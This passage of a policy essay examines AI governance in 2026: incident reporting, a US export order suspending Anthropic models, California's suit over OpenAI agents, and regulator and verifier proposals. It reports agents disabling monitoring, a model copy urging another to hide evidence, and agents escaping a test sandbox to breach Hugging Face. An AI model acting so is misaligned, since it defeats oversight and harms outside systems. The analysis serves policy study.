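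A deadline of this sort would not have made OpenAI look at its records in June. A deadline that runs from discovery even gives a company a small reason to search less. New York's deadline can also run from a reasonable belief, but it will have little effect on a company that never collected the facts. To cover the first eight weeks, legislators would have to require developers to review what their agents do, and somebody would have to decide how thorough that review must be.

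Probably no AI law required a report on the Medicare incident. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. California's had, but because nobody was hurt, the incident would count only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI was the first to judge that, and a report would have gone to California officials, which would not have helped the Australian government. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit an agent that breaks into a computer system better, but it too leaves the provider to judge first what is serious.

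Other incidents may have come nearer to California's definition. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state's attorney general noted this report. An agent that switches off its own monitoring might well be deceiving its developer. It is much harder to judge whether the agent has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and two careful lawyers could advise differently on the same facts.

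The people who receive a report have choices too. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, received the email in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, staff read it on 11 September, told the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also points to delays in Canberra. Albanese wanted the investigation to establish why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. A strict deadline would have made the email arrive some weeks earlier, but it would not have changed what happened afterwards.

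### More than 80 incidents, counted by the company

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. To count them, someone at OpenAI had to decide what "lost control" meant.

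We can't tell from such a figure whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year, and one finds 80 of them by reviewing its records while the other finds 10. If both report honestly, the company with the more thorough review will look eight times as dangerous. METR took a similar view of the bad behaviour OpenAI told it about, which included one copy of a model trying to get another to conceal evidence. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught this behaviour and that the company had disclosed it. It also warned that a later model with a cleaner record might just have learned to avoid detection, and that a test before release couldn't rule this out.

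The cases of 2026 show that particular failures can happen. Agents got into outside systems, and a large developer took weeks to tell a foreign government. The cases are poor evidence of how often such failures happen or how companies differ, because most of what outsiders know came from one developer's searches of its own records and from the incidents that journalists found most alarming.

### A letter at 5:21 on a Friday

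California's law gives nobody the power to hold back a model because it is dangerous, so the company normally decides whether to release or withdraw one. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

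The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Before the release, officials from the US and British governments and several private organisations tested the safeguards alongside Anthropic's staff, for thousands of hours in total. But Anthropic decided how cautiously to set the classifiers and when the model was ready.

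Three days later the US government overruled Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days.

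The order was a licence requirement under the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The legal affairs site Lawfare points out that such a letter takes effect at once, without the usual draft rule and public comment period. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

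Lawfare thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The department cited a regulation about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but its order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department also relied on the *deemed export* rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country.

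That applies only if the company releases the technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a foreign company could train its own model on a huge number of Claude's answers, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. But the regulations don't treat finished software as released source code just because a determined engineer could reverse-engineer it.

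The department might have had a stronger basis for acting under an earlier published rule, which would have created a control category for model weights. The same administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 and, a year later, dealt with the problem by letter.

### What the letter gave as a reason

News agencies that saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Business Standard). Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it or saying how great it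 had to be before the department would act.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models and found that weaker ones, including its competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable took away nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and the government published no account against which to check the company's claims.

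| Decision point | Who chose in the June suspension |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Commerce Department: two named models from one company |
| Which risks count | Commerce Department: use by foreign military intelligence |
| Threshold | Commerce Department, without stating one |
| Test method | Amazon's researchers, then the government and both companies in talks |
| Whether mitigation is adequate | Commerce Department, after Anthropic had added a safeguard |
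| Exceptions | Commerce Department, through licences and approvals |
| Enforcement | Commerce Department, which threatened civil and criminal penalties |

Almost every choice moved from the company to one department, and none disappeared. In Davis's terms, nothing in the order confined or structured the department's discretion. Courts could in principle check it, and one lawsuit, filed on 23 June, argued that using a model over the internet was not an export.

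A week later the dispute ended in a settlement of sorts. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the department allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In the letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models.

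These undertakings don't specify a level of safety that Fable failed to meet on 12 June but met on 30 June, so another developer couldn't learn from them how to avoid the same treatment. They may also extend the department's influence beyond the two models, since Anthropic promised to cooperate over future releases. Anthropic acknowledged the wider problem that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Somebody would still have to choose the score at which a model comes off the market.

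The government's method can be defended. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a rule that took six months to write would have been useless, and publishing the evidence might have helped attackers. But the government could still act quickly and keep its evidence secret under a statute that set out in advance how serious and how imminent a danger must be before it intervenes. A draft bill from Anthropic would set such criteria, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

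The absence of criteria matters more because the administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic. It had barred the company from the Pentagon in February and tried to label it a supply chain risk. Outsiders therefore had no stated test for judging whether the June order was a safety decision or a continuation of the quarrel. The earlier dispute doesn't show that the order was a pretext, and Amazon's report gives a more ordinary explanation for it.

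### Is Washington regularly holding up models?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has since made a stronger claim, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim appears in passing in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the group's blueprint for federal legislation, which argues for replacing the present arrangements.

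Two known cases are relevant. The June suspension fits the words about criteria well, but it concerned models that were already on sale. The second case is GPT-5.6. According to Reuters, OpenAI delayed its full public launch at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

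Two cases in one month show that officials were willing to intervene, but they are too few to support the word "regularly". "Preventing" is also too strong for a launch that a company postponed when asked. Officials may have made other requests that neither side has disclosed, which is one of the difficulties with governing by request.

Because officials had made a request and not issued an order, OpenAI formally kept the choice, and there was no licence requirement for anyone to challenge in court. In practice, a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its main product at 90 minutes' notice might not have felt very free to refuse. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't settle the matter, since METR had said that none of them was a robust measurement. The launch depended on what OpenAI and some officials thought prudent, and on a negotiation that outsiders couldn't follow.

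By the autumn, some in the industry wanted more restraint than the government did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers in September to slow down because he feared that a group of agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. President Trump dismissed such calls as coming from "negative forces", CNA reports. His administration had forced one company to withdraw a model in June, but in September it did not want to slow the industry as a whole. The export regulations did not require it to be consistent, because they let officials decide when to send a letter.

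### California asks a judge

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. During a test, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the complaint, the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days.

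Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for the penalties in the state's new AI law.

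Both standards are about as open-ended as a duty of care. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge who took up that argument would be applying something close to Learned Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss, and would have no more guidance than Hand had on how likely the next escape is.

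The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, so if Bonta wins, the judge will have to address which safeguards are enough. If the order required OpenAI to keep dangerous models in an "adequately isolated" environment, OpenAI would have to interpret that phrase, and the judge would punish a wrong interpretation. A rule that no model may have an internet connection during certain tests would be easy to check but might soon be out of date. With either order, the court would be writing something like a safety standard after hearing a case about only one company, using evidence that two opposing parties had selected.

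OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out his company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He has a point, because enforcement always involves some choice of target. Attorney General Bonta had plenty of material on OpenAI because the company had published technical reports, commissioned outside ones and told his office about its incidents. His complaint draws on some of those disclosures, while also accusing the company of a lack of transparency. Other developers may conclude that disclosing problems makes them more likely to be sued. They may also conclude that they would fare worse in court if they kept quiet and were later found out, which would encourage them to disclose.

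The suit was difficult for the state to bring. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI investment, half of it in OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who depends on voters could have found reasons to wait, and neither law required him to act.

The court would also have to decide how to count violations when setting penalties. The complaint asks for $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the judge instead counted a separate violation for every person who relied on a misleading statement, 100,000 such people would bring the total to $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, so someone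 would have to determine which profits came from it.

No court has ruled on these allegations. A few days before Bonta filed, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations brought a separate case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade report on both suits. They want the companies to suspend all further development because, they argue, the companies can't adequately control the systems they build. In his narrower suit, Bonta asks a judge to decide how OpenAI should run its tests.

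## Proposals to have a regulator set the safety standard

A ruling in California's case would bind only OpenAI, and it would come months after the tests went wrong. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would have a regulator set requirements in advance for every frontier developer. Their supporters complain, as Ignacio Cofone (2026) did in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that companies increasingly set the standards regulators use to assess those companies' systems. The proposals differ on who should judge whether a company has done enough and whether officials need a court's permission to switch off a model.

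None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits or let officials suspend a model, but Congress has yet to pass any, as Jonathan Tam noted in *United States*. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could still veto it. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members, and Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members.

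California may move sooner. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants to act as soon as he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Australia's government plans a regulator, and the British House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own list of gaps in the law on 18 November. The first gap listed in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is the definition of harms and acceptable risks. Others include the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop a model.

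### California's plan

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in September and took it to Washington in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), he offered the 85-page plan as a template for federal law. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the plan with advice from four outside experts.

Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed private verifiers would turn them into test procedures and assess developers continuously, from training through deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that verifiers would have enough access to the models to make these assessments and would give regulators unredacted findings. In Illinois, by contrast, even the attorney general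 gets a redacted audit report.

It is less clear which companies the standards would apply to, and the legislature would have to decide. The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to baselines for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties on major developers of advanced models. A two-person company that adapts another company's model would fall under the first description but not the second.

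The news organisation CalMatters reports that the plan would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the definition of a critical incident. In a written statement it quotes, Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He didn't mention the baselines or the verifiers, which would be harder to write into law.

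### From "adequately" to a test result

Suppose the legislature, following this model, enacts a single duty to "reduce catastrophic risk adequately". California law already defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries and property damage in one incident. The legislature could also specify how much reduction is adequate, but if it says only "adequately", it leaves that decision to the agency.

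The agency then sets a baseline under which a model that could substantially help a trained biologist make a weapon may be sold only if its safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts to get that help. A company could no longer avoid the safeguards by deciding that only models that help novices need them.

The licensed verifier has to turn the baseline into a test. One verifier sends the model 1,000 requests from a prepared list, and the safeguards block 970 (97 per cent). Another hires 20 specialists and gives them a week to get past the safeguards, which block 340 of their 400 attempts (85 per cent). The model passes with the first verifier and fails with the second, although both have applied the same standard competently.

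When a regulator sets the safety standard, the developer still chooses the safeguards, and if its model fails a test, it can rework them and have the model tested again. If the developer can also choose the verifier, it will choose one that works from a fixed list of tests, and after a test or two its engineers will have a good idea of what is on the list. But once a model has failed, the developer is not allowed to release it just because its own staff think the test was unfair.

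A court may become involved in two situations. If officials order the model off the market, a judge will have to decide whether their evidence was strong enough. If the model passes and someone is hurt anyway, a jury can find that a reasonable developer would have blocked more than 95 per cent, unless the statute makes compliance a defence.

| Who | What they receive | What they still choose |
|---|---|---|
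| Legislature | A public worry about catastrophe | Whom the duty covers, and whether to define "adequately" |
| Agency | "Adequately" | The dangerous capability, and the figure of 95 per cent |
| Verifier | 95 per cent | Which attempts count, who makes them and for how long |
| Developer | A test to pass | The safeguards, and perhaps the verifier |
| Court | A shutdown order or an injured plaintiff | Whether the evidence justified the order, or whether passing was enough |

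The agency, instead of the developer, now chooses the threshold, and it sets the same one for every developer. Most of the discretion the developer has lost over testing has gone to the verifier. The agency could take over some of it by requiring at least 500 hours of attempts by people with stated qualifications, or by retesting a few models itself. Since it would receive unredacted findings, it could also notice if one verifier's clients nearly always scored 97. However, a detailed test specification would quickly become outdated, and for some years an agency that can't write one will probably let the verifiers test as they choose.

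The proposed power to cap *recursive self-improvement* is much vaguer. The governor's office describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. A company could avoid fitting that description by having one engineer approve each change, even if the engineer approved 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day, or one about every 14 seconds. The plan would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That amount can be measured, but someone would still have to decide at what level the cap applies.

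### Checking the promise and judging the promise

The federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have companies report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research and whether supervisors could still properly assess the volume of output they faced. The regulator would have to judge how little review time is too little, but this would be a better test than whether a human took part.

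Like the state laws, the blueprint starts from the developer's safety framework. Each company would have to state how it evaluates five kinds of risk, what level of capability requires it to respond, and when it would tell the government. A regulator would then set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise them regularly.

ARI distinguishes two checks on a developer. In a compliance check, an examiner determines whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework requires a biological weapons test before every release, the examiner looks for evidence of that test. In an adequacy check, an examiner determines whether the framework meets the federal minimum, so a weak or badly designed test would fail even if the company ran it faithfully. The blueprint allows private verifiers to do compliance checks eventually, but it never allows the government to delegate adequacy checks.

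This is a sensible place for the line, because a company gains far more from a lenient view of what counts as adequate than from a lenient view of whether it kept its records. But the line is less sharp than ARI suggests. ARI calls compliance a technical determination against a fixed standard, yet an examiner still has to decide how serious a broken promise is, as in Illinois. Judging adequacy could also become fairly mechanical if the federal minimum were precise. How much discretion remains depends on how precise the regulator's text is, which the blueprint leaves to the regulator.

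Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January, someone would have to reintroduce it. The bill divides developers differently, into three tiers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would report incidents and publish facts about its models. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a framework and a yearly audit of whether it complied. A "very large" developer, for which those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

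Besides checking compliance, these verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The FRONTIER Act would thus give private bodies the same judgement that ARI wants public bodies to keep permanently, and would do so for the companies where that judgement matters most.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license and oversee verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists what else the Under Secretary would have to settle by regulation, including the minimum requirements for frameworks, the rules on conflicts of interest and the minimum content of a verifier's assessment. Those regulations would determine nearly all of what "adequate"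 means. The bill creates the post in one line of its definitions and appropriates no money for it.

In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would let Commerce officials order corrections where a developer had not adequately reduced a risk. The department would then make the final decision on mitigation within the executive branch, which brings the bill closer to ARI's design. The department would still rely on assessments by verifiers hired by the companies.

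| Decision point | California's plan | FRONTIER Act as introduced | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Legislature, which has yet to choose | Congress; the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds | Congress: 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year on training; regulator adjusts the first |
| Which risks count | Legislature; catastrophic risks only | Congress | Congress lists five; regulator may add more |
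| Threshold | State agency | Developer, above the Under Secretary's minimum | Developer, above the regulator's minimum |
| Test method | Licensed verifier | Developer, then a licensed verifier for the largest | Developer, then government examiners |
| Whether mitigation is adequate | Verifier, then the state | Licensed verifier for the largest | Government only |
| Exceptions | Court, by suspending a shutdown order | Developer, by redacting what it publishes | Regulator, by finding that a looser requirement is equally safe |
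| Enforcement | State officials and courts | Federal and participating state attorneys general; Commerce Secretary for suspensions | Government and courts |

PolicyRisk, which also summarises the bill, reports that the Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds in the first row by rule and would review them at least every two years. The official would have no power to lower them. If more efficient training methods produced a dangerous model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring its developer under the law. The blueprint, by contrast, lets the regulator adjust the threshold as it becomes a worse guide to capability.

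Others think it is too early for a regulator to set the standard. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the approach behind California's present law, under which companies design their own practices and must disclose the evidence, and the government verifies their claims. Acting too soon could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for good evidence could leave the public exposed. Mandatory disclosure would produce that evidence in the meantime. This is a fair case against writing detailed standards right away, but it offers little guidance on what a regulator should do when it has verified a company's evidence, finds the risk too high, and has no authority to object.

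### Who has to go to court

The FRONTIER Act, California's plan, the blueprint and a draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to legislators all provide some way to stop a dangerous model.

| Design | Who stops the model | On what finding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's plan | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Order holds unless the developer persuades a court to suspend it |
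| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90, with an expedited hearing |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials named in the statute | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Order lapses after 72 hours unless the government petitions a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge | Harm above stated thresholds | Model runs until the judge rules |

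The June suspension lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it in that time. The blueprint would have required the government to take its evidence to a judge within the first three days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could have covered all 18 days, but the Secretary would have had to issue a written finding and carry the burden of proof at a hearing.

The designs differ in who is harmed by a mistake while the dispute continues. If a model earns $20 million a day, a groundless order costs its developer $60 million in 72 hours and $900 million in 45 days. If the model is helping someone build a weapon, that person could succeed while a judge is still reading affidavits. Anthropic's draft protects companies best against arbitrary officials but would be the slowest in an emergency. A judge can act within hours on simple evidence, but evidence about a model's capabilities is rarely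 simple.

All four findings contain words that somebody will have to interpret. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves "impending" open to interpretation. California's officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and rescind the order once the danger had passed. A judge could enforce those limits. CalMatters describes the power as one for cases in which a company refuses to act, and the threat of an order might settle most cases before officials issued one.

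The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because an administration that wanted to avoid the hearing could again cite the danger of use by foreign military intelligence and rely on the export regulations. Whether the courts would accept this depends on how they distinguish that danger from catastrophic risk.

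Besides emergency orders, the blueprint includes another way to halt a company's work. Frameworks would have to set out conditions for halting, and ARI suggests that a company halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. If a regulator's objection alone counts as a dispute, officials could delay a release for months without finding an emergency or being bound by the 72-hour limit. A statute would need to specify who may raise a dispute and how soon it must be resolved.

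### Competing private regulators

The idea behind California's licensed verifiers goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. One of the two helped to advise the state. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must buy regulation from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcomes, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

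A government could set a maximum number of serious accidents per million kilometres for self-driving cars. One private regulator might require more sensors, while another might analyse near misses from every car each night. The government wouldn't need to understand either method, since it could count the accidents. It would still decide how much harm is tolerable, but would leave the private regulators to decide how to prevent it.

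Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers join a licensed private body and meet its standards in return for protection from tort claims over what customers do with their models. The government would supervise the private bodies and could revoke their licences. The scheme would address many developers' worry that they could follow every known good practice and still lose before a jury. It would also transfer more discretion than the other proposals, because a certificate from the private body would replace a court's judgement about reasonable care in those cases. ARI rejects this, since under its blueprint no examination creates immunity or even a presumption in the company's favour.

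Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market depends on counting failures, but with catastrophic AI risk there may be none until it is too late. The government would then have to judge the methods directly, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Smaller incidents could help if they reliably came before large ones. The idea looks stronger for security breaches and escaped agents, where there are already dozens of cases, than for biological weapons.

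Critics also expect companies to shop for lenient verifiers. Suppose that a model has a serious weakness and that the state has licensed three verifiers, which would find it with probabilities of 90, 60 and 30 per cent. A developer that wants to pass will hire the third. If the state assigned one at random, the average chance of finding the weakness would double to 60 per cent. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer picks one verifier and the government assigns another. If the assigned one comes at random from the remaining two, the chance that at least one of them finds the weakness is

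1 − 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 82.5 per cent.

This assumes that the two work independently. Verifiers who trained in the same few laboratories would tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower.

Under California's plan, the state would only consider assigning verifiers. The auditor trial in Gujarat is a good argument for going further, at least as part of a wider package. ARI would add a fund that all fees pass through, compulsory rotation, and a cap on the share of a verifier's revenue that may come from one developer. The cap can't be very tight because there are so few developers. A verifier with only five clients must get at least 20 per cent of its income from one of them.

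Evaluators' dependence on developers' cooperation may also be a bigger problem than money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. An evaluator that needs a developer's access and permission to publish has reason to be tactful even if nobody pays it. A legal right of access would change that, whereas a central fund would not. California's plan comes close to such a right by requiring that licensed verifiers get sufficient access to the models.

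There may be too few verifiers for these proposals to matter soon. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) describes lawmakers who want compulsory audits and are still learning about the pitfalls. ARI thinks no healthy market for verification exists yet and proposes that the government do all the examinations at first. Private verifiers would take over one kind of risk at a time, once an official certifies that enough of them are competent. The government would still do some examinations so that its staff didn't lose the skill.

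### What the courts leave to an agency

Any federal standard will end up in court, and three recent Supreme Court decisions affect how much of the regulator's judgement would survive there.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a fisheries agency's rule that herring boat owners must pay for the observers it put on board. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not clearly say that these owners had to pay for them. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine, so judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may consider the agency's view.

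Agencies keep some discretion under the decision. The Court accepted that Congress may give an agency the power to define a term, or may use flexible words such as "reasonable" that leave it some room. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its bounds and reasoned properly. The agency's discretion therefore depends heavily on how Congress words the statute. If Congress requires safeguards that are "adequate, as determined by the Under Secretary", a developer will struggle to argue that the Under Secretary should have chosen 90 per cent and not 95. If Congress defines a covered model by a technical phrase and the agency stretches the phrase to catch one more company, the judge will decide what the phrase means. Courts still usually leave questions of fact to the agency, such as whether a safeguard blocked 340 attempts or 360.

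The second case concerned whether Congress may delegate such choices at all. Under the *nondelegation* doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was a challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions without naming a figure. The Court held, by six votes to three, that "sufficient" gave enough guidance because it barred the Commission from collecting less or more than the programme needed. A duty to adequately reduce defined catastrophic risks would probably survive on the same reasoning, particularly if the statute listed the risks and the factors to weigh.

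Consumers' Research matters even more for verifiers. A private company calculates how much the telephone fund needs, and the challengers argued that the Commission had given it public power. The Court disagreed because the company only advises and the Commission decides. A verifier resembles that company if it reports to the Under Secretary, who decides whether to act. The arrangement would be much harder to defend in court if a verifier's failing grade barred a model from sale and no official could review the grade. ARI leaves every binding consequence to the government, which fits this case law well.

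Since 1935 the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect members of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause. In June 2026 it ended removal protections for agency officials. A president who dislikes an AI standard can therefore dismiss the person who wrote it, and the successor will know the reason for the dismissal. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have had little independence anyway, being appointed by the Commerce Secretary without a fixed term. But the ruling weakens designs that rely on a regulator's independent judgement, as the blueprint does. A new appointee could stop inspections without following any procedure, though repealing a standard would normally require a public one.

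Together, the rulings move some interpretation of statutes from agencies to judges and some control over policy from agencies to the president, while leaving Congress free to delegate. They bind California much less, because state courts have their own case law on state agencies. Those courts generally interpret statutes for themselves and give an agency's view the weight they think it deserves, but they defer considerably to rules that the legislature has told an agency to make.

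### Vague powers, many laws and captured officials

Opponents of these designs fear that "adequate" will mean whatever an official wants. A company can't plan for a standard it learns about after investing billions, and an administration with a grudge against a company can call its safeguards inadequate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has raised similar objections to a regulatory framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and others worry about a patchwork of state laws. The events of June make the fear about officials' discretion credible.

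Supporters reply that officials exercised that discretion without any safety statute, and that a statute would narrow it. Under the blueprint, an emergency order requires stated criteria and evidence that a judge will examine, and developers can read the standards before they build. An agency that must publicly justify its standard is also easier to challenge than one that sends confidential letters. This reply addresses the complaint about arbitrary orders better than the complaint about vagueness, because until the regulator writes its first standards, a company reading the statute will know which risks it must reduce but not by how much.

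Differing state rules burden companies. If California requires a report in 48 hours and New York in 72, a developer can meet the shorter deadline. But if one state requires tests with the safeguards switched on and another with them off, the developer may have to run both. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois acts. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. That comparison is easy for deadlines. It would be harder for tests, because a court would have to decide which of two methods is more protective. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's plan as "a floor, not a ceiling".

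Regulatory capture worries people who otherwise want strong rules. The regulator will depend on companies for information, recruit from them and lose staff to them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Allison Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both firms renewed their calls for regulation on 30 November and cited their own decisions to pause tests and releases. These calls may well be sincere, but a company that helps to write a standard tends to know that it can meet it, while a smaller rival may be unable to.

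Besides rotation and limits on moving between the regulator and industry, ARI proposes a minimum standard that the regulator may tighten at each review but may never change in a way that reduces the public's margin of safety. This is a good defence against the kind of drift seen in Australian nursing homes. At least on paper, it also restrains a new appointee instructed to relax everything.

ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if the margin of safety stays the same, so applying the rule takes judgment. Suppose safeguards must block 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and people make 1,000 attempts a year, so ten succeed. A company introduces identity checks and predicts that attempts will fall to 200. If the prediction is right, six would succeed with 97 per cent blocked, and the public would be safer under the looser requirement. The regulator has to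 decide whether to believe the company's estimate.

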